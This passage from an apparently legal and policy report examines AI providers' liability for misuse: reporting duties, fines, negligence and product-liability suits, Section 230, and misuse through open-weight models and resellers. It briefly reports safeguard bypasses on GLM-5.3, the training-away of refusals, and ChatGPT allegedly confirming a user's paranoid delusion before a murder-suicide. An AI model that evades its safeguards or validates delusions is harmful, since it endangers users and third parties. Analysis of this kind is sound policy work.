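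Companies have a reason to keep some of their reporting criteria vague, since a person planning an attack could avoid whatever triggers a report. Cheon and colleagues answer that a company can publish the facts it considers, such as a target or a weapon, without revealing how its software detects them. This seems a reasonable compromise, because someone planning an attack can already guess that naming a school is risky, while someone describing a violent fantasy to a chatbot may not know that a detective could read it.

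The criteria would also rule out reporting the invoice fraud from earlier sections, because a threat to property alone does not meet the first criterion. They do not apply to OpenAI's referral of the Cambodian scam network, which began with a tip.

### Two systems that require reports

US law already requires some private companies to report their customers. Online services must report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes reports to the police. Banks must send suspicious activity reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury.

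| | Child sexual abuse material | Suspicious bank transactions |
|---|---|---|
| When the duty begins | The company actually knows of apparent material | The bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect a crime, generally involving at least $5,000 |
| Must the company search? | No | Yes, it must monitor transactions |
| Deadline | As soon as reasonably possible | Usually 30 days, or 60 if the bank has no suspect |
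| Reports | 36.2 million in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024 | 4.6 million in fiscal year 2023 |
| Penalty for failing to report | Up to $850,000 for a large provider's first knowing and wilful failure, $1 million for later ones | Civil fines and criminal charges |
| May the company tell the customer? | The reporting duty does not require it | No |

AI companies, including Anthropic, already take part in the first system. The duty to report works comparatively well there because the image itself is illegal, and a reviewer can usually recognise it without predicting what the user will do next.

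The law also does not require companies to look for the material, partly because of the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches by the government. If a law forced a provider to search private files, a court might treat the provider as an agent of the state and exclude the evidence it found from a trial. A law that ordered AI companies to scan every conversation for threats could face the same objection. Requiring them to report only threats they had already found would avoid that objection, but it would also give them a reason to look less.

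Banks, by contrast, must both monitor and report. In October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty to failures that included leaving most of its transactions unmonitored, and agreed to pay about $3 billion. In the invoice fraud, a bank that ignored the supplier's new account would have a legal problem, but the AI provider whose model wrote the letter has no comparable duty to report.

### Too many reports

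Both systems produce more reports than investigators can follow up. Cheon and colleagues cite a 2024 Stanford Internet Observatory study that found that many reports of child abuse material were poor and that police were overloaded. An officer with hundreds of such reports may be unable to tell which one concerns a child in danger. The fall from 36.2 million reports to 20.5 million does not show that the problem shrank, partly because NCMEC began letting companies bundle related incidents into one report.

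The Bank Policy Institute, a banking lobby, surveyed 19 banks about 2017. They had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on 4% of reports. If that share held across all 19, about one alert in 625 led to a follow-up:

640,000 × 0.04 = 25,600 follow-ups

16,000,000 ÷ 25,600 = 625 alerts for each follow-up

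The lobby wants lighter rules, and the number of follow-ups understates the reports' value because investigators also search old reports without contacting the bank. Still, the figures show how much work banks can put into reports that nobody acts on.

Threats of violence would probably be worse, because a provider has to predict behaviour. To illustrate what happens when a company lowers its reporting threshold, suppose a chatbot has 500 million users and 50 of them will attack someone in the coming year. These numbers are invented.

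| What the provider reports | Users reported | Future attackers among them | Share who are future attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imminent threats against an identifiable target | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| Every conversation that alarms a reviewer | 50,000 | 40 | 0.08% |

The broader rule reaches 30 more attackers but produces 49,500 more reports, or 1,650 for each additional attacker. Some people would accept that many reports to prevent a school shooting. But the police may be unable to stop a person who has committed no crime, and by the 1,000th report they may have stopped taking the provider's warnings seriously.

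Heavy penalties push companies towards the broader rule. Suppose a provider faces a $10 million penalty if it fails to report a user who then attacks someone, and a report costs it $200 in staff time. It saves money by reporting anyone whose chance of attacking exceeds 1 in 50,000:

$200 ÷ $10,000,000 = 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000

In the example, even the broader group has an average chance of 1 in 1,250. The provider would report everyone in that group and then look for more people to report, because it is not harmed by a mistaken police visit.

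Economists have studied this problem in banking. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), by Előd Takáts, models banks that file too many reports because they fear fines for missing something. Each extra report makes the others less informative, so a larger fine can leave investigators knowing less. Takáts proposed smaller fines and a fee for each report. A fee would be awkward when the report might save a life, but another solution is to follow the rule on child abuse material and punish only companies that knew of the material and deliberately did not report it.

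### People who confide in a chatbot

Over-reporting first hurts people who meant no harm. A novelist may describe a massacre, and an angry employee may type things about a manager that he would never say aloud. A visit from armed officers is dangerous for both, and more dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis.

A less visible harm of reporting is that people may stop asking for help. Cheon and colleagues cite studies of government surveillance, which found that after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by American intelligence in 2013, fewer people read Wikipedia articles on sensitive subjects and searches for terms that might interest the government declined. Another study found that patients sometimes hid suicidal thoughts from clinicians because they feared coercive treatment. None of this research measured what people tell chatbots, so the size of the effect there is unknown.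 It could be smaller than in these studies, since many users may never learn that a provider refers conversations to the authorities, or larger, since users tell a chatbot things they would not type into a search engine.

Some ChatGPT users already object to having their chats read. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports a proposed class action by two users, who allege that OpenAI misled them about privacy while outside contractors reviewed conversations without their consent.

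A provider can respond to some dangers without involving the police. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced a feature that lets ChatGPT users choose a trusted contact. If its software detects a serious risk of self-harm, it tells the user that OpenAI may notify that person. Trained staff review the case before notifying the contact, aiming to finish within an hour, and they don't share a transcript. This gives a suicidal user a reason to keep talking. The approach works less well for threats against other people, because the contact may be unable to stop an attack or may be the intended victim.

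The argument for some duty to report is strong. A doctor or therapist may break confidentiality to prevent a killing, and courts may sometimes require them to act, as *Tarasoff* shows. An AI company that has read a credible plan for a school shooting has no better reason to stay silent. If the decision is left to the company, its fear of bad publicity or of losing customers can affect who gets a warning. Companies also don't publish how many referrals they make or how often they are mistaken, so nobody outside can tell whether they report too many people or too few.

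A narrow duty would avoid much of the harm. It could apply only when a trained reviewer concludes, from facts in the conversation, that a user poses a serious and imminent danger to other people. Cheon and colleagues would waive the requirement of imminence when a user has clearly prepared for an attack, such as by obtaining a weapon or scouting a location, and a person has confirmed that the user intends to attack and has a realistic chance of carrying it out. The provider would send the police the relevant excerpts and the details needed to find the user, and the police would need a warrant for the rest. A judge would have to approve any use of the conversation to punish the user for the words alone.

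Such a duty might not have required a report in the case that prompted the debate. OpenAI says it saw no credible and imminent planning in June 2025, in which case the duty would have applied only under the exception. British Columbia says the reviewers wanted to call the police and their superiors stopped them. A rule that took the decision away from senior managers would have made a difference only if the province is right.

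The duty would also cover less of a provider's business than it seems to. The provider may be unable to identify someone who uses a downstream customer's app, or to review a conversation under zero data retention. The law would have to require the customer to respond to a warning from the provider. Otherwise, the provider could comply fully by sending the police a report that doesn't identify the user.

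A regulator would learn little by counting referrals, since a company can raise the number by reporting more harmless people. The regulator would learn more by reading a sample of the cases that reviewers considered referring but decided not to, such as OpenAI's case from June 2025.

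## What penalties and damages can a provider face?

A provider that fails to report or stop a dangerous user can owe money in two ways. A regulator can fine the provider for breaching its own duties, even if nobody was harmed. A victim can also sue for damages over what the user did, whether or not the provider broke an AI law. After the hospital attack, for instance, the European Commission could fine the provider for reporting late, but none of the fine would go to an injured patient, who would have to sue for compensation.

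### Fines for breaking a provider's own duties

Under the AI Act, the Commission may fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is more. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the ceiling is:

0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million

The €15 million figure matters only for providers with a turnover below €500 million.

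According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. It therefore can't fine a company just because a criminal got past reasonable safeguards. It must also consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and what commitments the provider made under a code of practice. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

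The American state laws have much lower limits. Under SB 53, California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that withholds a required document, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. New York's RAISE Act will allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature first passed had limits of $10 million and $30 million.

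The table applies these limits to the same provider, treating a euro and a dollar as equal for simplicity.

| Law | Maximum | Share of yearly turnover | Time the provider takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | €600 million | 3% | 11 days |
| SB 53, each violation | $1 million | 0.005% | 26 minutes |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 0.005% | 26 minutes |
| RAISE Act, each later violation | $3 million | 0.015% | 79 minutes |

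California would have to prove 600 violations to match the EU's maximum, and New York would have to prove 201. It is unclear how courts would count violations. If a provider promised to screen requests for help with biological weapons, then stopped screening for 30 days, that could be one violation or 30. Neither state law lets a victim of misuse sue under it. The fines may still have some effect, because a public finding of a violation would embarrass the company and a victim could use it as evidence in a separate lawsuit.

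Penalties could also apply to a provider's customers. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, proposes that developers register their most advanced models with the government and face penalties for incomplete or fraudulent disclosures. Businesses that bought access without checking the registration would also face penalties, as employers do when they don't check that a worker is legally allowed to work. The app company in the invoice fraud would then have a reason to avoid an unregistered provider, though registration would not show whether the provider catches fraud.

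### False claims about safety

Consumer protection law covers ordinary products as well as catastrophic risks, so it can apply where the AI laws do not. But it mostly punishes companies for misleading people, and a provider can fail to stop misuse without misleading anyone.

The FTC drew this line in a case that resembles the invoice fraud. Rytr sold an AI writing service that could produce fake customer reviews. The FTC's *Rytr Order* recounts the agency's two original theories, that Rytr had given its users the means to deceive consumers and that it was unfair to offer a service that could produce many reviews without regard for accuracy. In December 2024 the FTC approved a settlement that banned Rytr from offering such a service.

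A year later, under new leadership, the FTC set the settlement aside. DiResta (2026) explains in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* that the complaint had not alleged that Rytr wrote deceptive marketing itself, that its product was inherently deceptive, or that it "knew or had reason to know" its users would break the law. By this reasoning, the FTC would probably not act against the letter-writing app or its provider unless one of them had reason to know about the fraudster.

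The FTC still pursues companies that make false claims about their AI products. DiResta's examples include an $18 million judgment against Air AI and its owners over earnings claims and refund guarantees, and an order against Workado for overstating the accuracy of its tool for detecting AI-written text. A provider's false claims about its fraud monitoring would be similar. The FTC generally cannot impose a civil penalty for a first deception of this sort, but it can obtain an order and then seek more than $50,000 for each violation.

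On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. They cite guardrails that users can easily get round, violence that ChatGPT allegedly encouraged or assisted, and the attack on Hugging Face. Iowa added a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Florida had brought a similar case in June, and Texas sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in October, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

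These cases are pending, but they could be expensive for providers. Texas's consumer protection law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. If a court counted each misled customer as a violation, the maximum for 100,000 customers would be $1 billion. A judge could instead count each misleading statement, which would make the maximum far smaller.

### Suing for negligence

To win damages for negligence, a victim must show that the provider owed a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused a kind of harm the provider could have foreseen. Each of these is harder to prove when another person committed the crime.

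The closest pending case concerns a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 that killed two people and wounded six. According to PBS, the lawsuit alleges that the accused gunman asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest, and that OpenAI should have designed ChatGPT to alert someone when the police might need to investigate. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's September 2026 answer that it had no way of knowing about the attack in advance and no legal duty to alert anyone. Florida's attorney general has also opened a criminal investigation.

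Whether a provider owed a legal duty depends partly on whether it failed to prevent a crime or helped with it. Claims that a provider should have warned the police, including those over Tumbler Ridge, are difficult because courts usually require a special relationship like the one in *Tarasoff*. A claim that the model's answers contributed to the crime may avoid this requirement.

A judge accepted a version of this argument in *Bouck v. Meta*, a case brought by investors who lost money to a stock scam advertised on Facebook. They alleged that the scammers used Meta's AI tool to generate text and images for the ads. In March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg let the negligence claim continue without a special relationship because Meta had allegedly done "more than just sit idle", according to *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog. The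 same reasoning arguably applies to an AI provider whose model writes a fraudulent letter.

The investors still lost in June, when the judge dismissed their case because federal securities law barred their state-law claims. Another judge dismissed two similar cases in July. Invoice fraud involves no securities, so the supplier's client would not face that obstacle. But the client lost only money, and courts are generally reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses.

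For breach, a court asks what a reasonable provider would have done. One traditional test, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose an extra review team would cost $5 million a year and reduce the yearly chance of a $1 billion cyberattack by one percentage point:

0.01 × $1 billion = $10 million

The team would prevent twice as much expected harm as it costs, so a provider that refused to hire it would look negligent. If the team reduced the chance of harm by only a tenth of a percentage point, the expected benefit would be $1 million and refusing would look reasonable. Estimating the reduction requires knowing detection rates, which providers don't publish.

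Evidence that a provider tried to prevent harm can help its defense. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 after ChatGPT produced false statements about a man. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reports that the court treated OpenAI's extensive work to reduce such errors as evidence that it had not been negligent. *Walters* was a defamation case with no criminal user, but a provider could make the same argument about its misuse monitoring.

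Causation is probably the weakest part of a claim over the invoice fraud. The fraudster could have written the letter himself or used another company's model, so better monitoring by this provider might not have saved the client's money. Causation would be easier to prove for the hospital attack if the logs show that the model found the weakness and wrote code the attackers could not have written themselves.

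Even then, the provider would argue that it isn't responsible because the criminals chose to attack. That argument usually fails if the risk of such a crime is what made the provider's conduct careless. A hotel that leaves its guests' doors unlocked can't escape liability by pointing out that the burglar chose to steal. According to CyberScoop, the family in the Florida case argues that ChatGPT's unsafe condition was "a substantial factor" in the death.

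Providers can foresee that someone will use their models for fraud and cyberattacks, because they publish reports describing such cases, but they may be unable to foresee that a particular user will commit a crime. OpenAI's defence in Florida relies on this second kind of foreseeability. So does the claim of negligent entrustment, which Law Commentary's *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged Role of ChatGPT* lists among several in the same lawsuit. Negligent entrustment traditionally covers people who hand something dangerous, such as a car, to someone they know or should know is unfit to use it. An AI provider would normally learn that a user is unfit only by monitoring them.

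### Is a model a product?

A victim who brings a product liability claim may not have to prove that the company was careless. The victim argues instead that the product was defective, for example because a safer design was available. But a court first has to decide that the software is a product.

In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida ruled on *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a chatbot app and a teenager's suicide. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that Judge Anne Conway treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app, but not where they concerned "ideas or expressions within the app". She also found that the boy's mother had properly alleged a duty of care. AP (2025) reported that she rejected the companies' free speech defence at that stage. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so there was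 no verdict.

The judge's distinction is hard to apply to misuse. A missing age check is clearly part of an app's design. But if a model gives a user instructions for an attack, the victim can call the lack of a filter a design defect, while the provider can call the instructions an expression of ideas.

California courts may provide more guidance. In February 2026, a court in San Francisco brought together twelve cases against OpenAI, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Most of the allegations concern psychological harm or suicide among users. One case concerns harm to a third party, Suzanne Adams, whose son Stein-Erik Soelberg killed her and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Her executor is suing in the state court, and Soelberg's estate is suing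 in federal court. In April, Judge Seeborg let the federal case continue alongside the state one, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, but he did not decide whether ChatGPT was a product or whether OpenAI owed Adams a duty.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product, even when customers reach it through the cloud, so a closed provider cannot avoid the directive by keeping its model on its own servers. The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

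An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the company was careless. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and it can presume the product was defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court can also presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely. These rules could help an outsider who cannot examine a provider's model or classifiers.

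The directive also bars a company from reducing what it owes the victim on the grounds that a third party contributed to the harm. A patient injured in the hospital attack could therefore claim against the provider even though criminals carried it out. The patient would still have to show that the model was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. A court considers reasonably foreseeable use in deciding this, but it is uncertain whether a model is defective merely because a criminal can get useful answers from it.

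The directive would not help the victim of the invoice fraud. People can claim under it for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not for purely financial losses, and companies cannot claim. The hospital could not use it to recover the cost of its own systems either.

### Does Section 230 protect a chatbot's answers?

Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Facebook can rely on it when a user posts something defamatory. A chatbot writes its own answers, so its provider has a weaker claim to the same protection. Legal experts told Fortune (2025) that it was unclear whether the law applied to AI-generated content, and in some cases unlikely.

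Judge Seeborg decided two cases on the same day in March 2026 that show when Section 230 might protect a provider. In *Bouck*, it did not protect Meta at that stage because Meta's AI tool had allegedly written some of the false statements. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, which concerned the same kind of scam, it did protect Meta because the scammers had written the advertisements and Meta's software had only spread them. A provider's model usually writes much more of the content than Meta's advertising tool does, so *Bouck* is the closer comparison.

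In an earlier case, *Ryan v. X Corp.* (December 2024), the same federal court found that a website kept its protection when it used generative AI to moderate content, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. The letter-writing app could cite this ruling if it used AI to screen messages its subscribers had written, but less easily if AI wrote the messages.

*The Pipe, Not the Posts* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) warns that features which generate new material could lose both Section 230 and First Amendment protection, so a provider whose answer is too original for Section 230 may not be able to defend it as its own speech. OpenAI has raised a free speech defence in the Florida State University case, and the widow who brought the case answered it in October (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

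None of these chatbot and advertising rulings came from an appeals court, but higher courts have started to limit Section 230 in related cases. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts allowed the state's case over Instagram's allegedly addictive design to continue, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* (2026). Federal hacking law raises a similar question about who is responsible for what software does. In August, a federal appeals court ruled that a person, not an AI agent, does the "accessing" under that law. Techdirt points out that the ruling leaves open the difficult question of which person is responsible.

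### Passing the cost to customers

Providers also use contracts to decide who pays. Their terms for business customers typically require the customer to enforce the usage policy against its own users and to cover the provider's costs if someone sues over the customer's app. The terms also limit what the customer can recover from the provider, often to the fees it paid in the previous year.

Suppose the app company pays the provider $60,000 a year, and victims of fraud win $2 million. If the victims win the money from the provider, the provider can demand the full $2 million from the app company. If they win it from the app company, the app company can recover at most $60,000 from the provider. The contract protects the provider in both cases, even if the provider was better placed to prevent the fraud.

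This protection depends on whether the customer can pay. If the app company has only $300,000, the provider must pay the other $1.7 million. The provider therefore has a financial reason to check whether its customers carry insurance, and perhaps to charge more to those that don't monitor their users.

A contract does not bind outsiders, so the supplier's client, which never agreed to the provider's terms, can sue either company. The EU's directive also forbids companies to use a contract to exclude or limit their liability to an injured person, and a provider cannot transfer its AI Act duties to a customer. In the United States, however, a victim would struggle to use the usage policy against the provider. The investors in *Bouck* argued that Meta had broken its own terms by allowing scam advertisements, but the judge read the terms as binding users, not as a promise that Meta would stop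 the advertisements.

### Can monitoring make a provider worse off?

Monitoring can increase a provider's liability, because several of the legal tests above depend on what the provider knew. After a crime, the victim's lawyers can ask why the provider flagged an account and left it open. They would have much less evidence if the provider had never looked. Javadi and colleagues saw this risk in 2020, and the lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge illustrate it, because their most damaging evidence is that OpenAI's own system flagged the shooter. This risk complicates the usual argument for liability, which is that a company that pays for harm will spend money to prevent it.

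The size of the problem depends on the legal standard. Suppose a provider that doesn't monitor faces ten serious incidents a year, each causing $20 million of harm. Monitoring costs $3 million and prevents six of them. The table shows the provider's expected yearly cost under three rules. The chances of losing each case are invented.

| Legal rule | Without monitoring | With monitoring |
|---|---|---|
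| Liable only if it knew about the user: 5% chance of losing without monitoring, 20% with it | 10 × 0.05 × $20m = $10m | 4 × 0.20 × $20m + $3m = $19m |
| Liable if it failed to take reasonable care: 20% chance without monitoring, 2% with it | 10 × 0.20 × $20m = $40m | 4 × 0.02 × $20m + $3m = $4.6m |
| Liable for every incident | 10 × $20m = $200m | 4 × $20m + $3m = $83m |

Under the first rule, monitoring prevents $120 million of harm but makes the provider $9 million worse off. Under the other two, monitoring saves the provider money. Liability therefore gives a provider a financial reason to monitor only if the law also holds it responsible for what it should have known.

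American courts have not settled on one of these rules. The FTC's reasoning in Rytr covers companies that had reason to know, which leaves some room to pursue a provider that avoided looking. *Walters* suggests that courts will credit real effort. In *Bouck*, Meta argued that software had reviewed the advertisements, so no employee knew they were fraudulent. The judge refused to let Meta avoid knowledge by having software do the first check. Goldman's blog criticises this part of the ruling as superficial, because companies now use software for a lot of screening and the judge did not explain when a machine's result counts as the company's knowledge.

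In the earlier example of a detector that examined 10 million accounts, fewer than 1% of its flags were correct. If every flag counted as knowledge, the provider would "know" about 10,000 innocent customers each month, and a lawyer could find a flag after almost any crime. A fairer test would be whether the provider reviewed its flags in a reasonable order and acted on the cases its reviewers confirmed.

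If a provider were liable for every incident, nobody would need to prove what it knew. But it would also have to pay for its users' crimes, including those no reasonable precaution could have stopped. It would probably respond by refusing many legitimate requests, particularly from security researchers. A fraudster could move to an open-weight model, whose developer has no logs and may have no money to pay damages.

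A safe harbour would protect a provider from some claims if it met conditions set in advance. The EU already has a limited one for hosting services. Under Article 7 of the Digital Services Act, a service does not lose its protection merely because it voluntarily looks for illegal content in good faith. This answers part of the concern Javadi and colleagues raised about the older law. However, a service must still act on what it finds, and chatbot providers may not count as hosting services.

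Proposals for AI have gone further in limiting developers' liability. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have given developers a defence against some injury claims if a private body had certified their model. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in Congress the same year, would protect developers from some lawsuits over professionals' use of AI if the developers publish certain information about their models. It is aimed at mistakes by users such as doctors and lawyers, so it would do little about criminal misuse.

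A safe harbour's effect on monitoring depends on its conditions. If a provider could qualify just by publishing a policy, it would have little reason to enforce that policy. A better condition would be a minimum detection rate in tests using accounts that the provider's staff could not recognise as test accounts. The provider would also need to keep enough records for a court to check what it did, since otherwise it could claim the protection and delete the evidence. Protection should end when a reviewer confirms serious misuse and the provider leaves the account open to keep the revenue.

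Even a well-designed safe harbour could discourage a provider from doing more than the minimum. Suppose the safe harbour requires providers to catch 75% of test accounts, and one company could catch 90% by spending another $2 million. If the company is immune at 75%, liability gives it no reason to spend the money. A regulator could raise the requirement as detection improves. Or the law could treat certification as evidence of reasonable care instead of granting full immunity, so that a victim could still win by showing that the provider ignored a cheap and effective precaution.

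## Which misuse lies beyond a provider's reach?

The fines, lawsuits and safe harbours in the previous section all depend on a supervised provider having served the wrongdoer. Some misuse never passes through such a provider, and some reaches one through intermediaries or in such small pieces that the provider can't recognise it or trace it to a person.

### Models that anyone can run

If the invoice fraudster downloads an open-weight model and runs it on his own computer, nobody else can see what he asks for. He doesn't need special equipment. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less. A leading model from a year ago can easily write a fake letter from a supplier.

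Many people use open models through hosting companies rather than on their own machines, and a host receives requests much as a closed provider does. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one host, Fireworks, was handling more than 40 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day in August 2026. That was twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March, though the later date favours Fireworks and the OpenAI figure leaves out ChatGPT. A host of that size could run classifiers and close accounts if a government required it. Rules for hosts would cover some of the misuse that closed providers can't reach, but not misuse by people who run models on their own machines.

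An open-weight model may still refuse some requests, but users who have the weights can often train the refusals away, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains. (AISI is Britain's AI Security Institute.)

GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in August 2026, had weak safeguards even before anyone altered it. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques bypassed these safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu. But AISI, which doesn't sell AI models, also found that the safeguards on two earlier Chinese models barely slowed its tests.

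The Republican chairs of two US House committees warned that American companies are rapidly adopting Chinese open-weight models, in a joint report published on 20 November (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Their examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on US servers to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families. Neither company had paid or signed a contract with a Chinese developer.

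These are ordinary business uses, and the chairs worried mainly about national security and dependence on China. Their findings matter for misuse because they show how few traces an open model leaves. A government can't estimate its use from the developer's sales, and a company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairs recommended an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. This would help a regulator trace use by honest companies, but not by criminals, who would not supply the list.

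The House report also describes break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek could have seen his requests if he used its online service. If he ran the model himself, the banks could see the intrusions, but no AI company could see the requests behind them.

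### How far behind are open models?

Researchers usually measure the lag by taking an open model's score and finding when a closed model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this for general ability. AISI measured hacking skills in July, and Barry made a similar estimate for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. AISI published the latest comparison, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), on 8 December.

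| Estimate | What it measured | Leading open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking tasks and attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | An index of cybersecurity tests | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| AISI, 8 December 2026 | Attacks on three new simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months, from Mythos 5 in June to the open weights in November |

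The July range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. The simulated networks had no defenders, so a good score does not show that a model could break into a hospital's well-defended network. The October figure is also uncertain because, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution in *The Epoch Brief*, some models' scores come from only a few tests.

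All four estimates compare open models with closed models that developers have released, at least to selected customers. Developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Raschka found that the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so a government that could somehow remove Chinese models from circulation would roughly double the general lag.

In December, AISI concluded that the gap between open and closed models in hacking had "broadly held" since July. The danger grows even if the lag stays constant, because open models can now do what only the best closed models could do in June.

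They also get cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If hacking follows the same trend, an attack that takes $1,000 of computing today will cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two.

How fast prices fall depends heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier studies that found declines from about threefold a year, on a mathematics competition, to a thousandfold a year. Prices also differ between models at any one time. AISI paid about $85 for one run of its simulated attack with Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated that a run with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which didn't get as far, cost $1.19. An attacker may accept the weaker performance because about 70 attempts with DeepSeek cost as much as one with Claude.

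### Resold and stolen access

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* concerns tools that let AI agents carry out an attack step by step. Security testers originally built these tools to find weaknesses in their clients' systems. Attackers reportedly used one of them, Artex, to compromise the European Commission in October. The agency attributes the falling cost of these attacks to attackers combining such tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

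A reseller obtains access to a closed model, honestly or otherwise, and sells it to people the provider may never have accepted. Their requests still pass through the provider's servers, so its classifiers can examine each one. But the account belongs to the reseller or to someone whose access was stolen, and many people's requests arrive under one name. The reseller could see who its customers are and what they ask for, but it has no reason to tell anyone because their payments are its income.

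The provider may notice that one account serves many unrelated people, or that many accounts behave as one, as OpenAI did with the 15,000 accounts in the copying campaign. Closing a reseller's accounts cuts off all its customers at once, until it gets new accounts. If someone steals a key, its owner may be the first to notice, because their bill goes up. The police could identify the end users by seizing the reseller's records, if it kept any.

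Identity checks make resale more expensive, but organised buyers can get round them. The House report says that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and copy their abilities.

The NCSC does not say in its warning how many attackers used open models and how many used resellers. A closed provider can do something about attackers who use resellers, but nothing about those who use open models. Victims can detect both groups because the current tools are noisy, and the agency thinks ordinary security measures would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

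### Apps and cloud platforms in between

The letter-writing app hides the fraudster from the provider without anyone breaking a rule. In *Generative AI Should Be Developed and Deployed Responsibly*, the Center for American Progress found in early 2024 that AI companies placed almost no safety requirements on apps built on their APIs, even though they expected much of their growth to come from those apps. It wanted AI companies to require content moderation in these apps and to let users and app companies report abuse. Providers have since added the checks described earlier, so the finding doesn't describe today's practice.

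The app company can notice a subscriber writing as six different suppliers only if it checks. Brown (2023) points out in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* that small companies selling AI services may lack the power, access or skill to deal with every risk, and need a way to pass problems to an upstream supplier that can. A provider could require the app to attach a unique code to each subscriber's requests. The provider could then group one person's letters without knowing his name, and ask the app company to identify him if they looked suspicious. However, a dishonest app company could make up the codes.

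A business can buy access to Claude from a large cloud company instead of from Anthropic, and its account and bill may then be with the cloud company. The contracts between the three companies determine who runs the filters and who keeps the logs. Under zero data retention, there may be no logs. If only the cloud company holds logs, the AI Office may be unable to get them under Article 91.

Regulators have held a company responsible for its business partners before. The Center for American Progress notes that the FTC fined Facebook nearly $5 billion partly because other companies had abused its platform and Facebook had failed to secure users' data. Facebook had chosen which companies could build on its platform, as an AI provider chooses its API customers.

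### Work divided among providers

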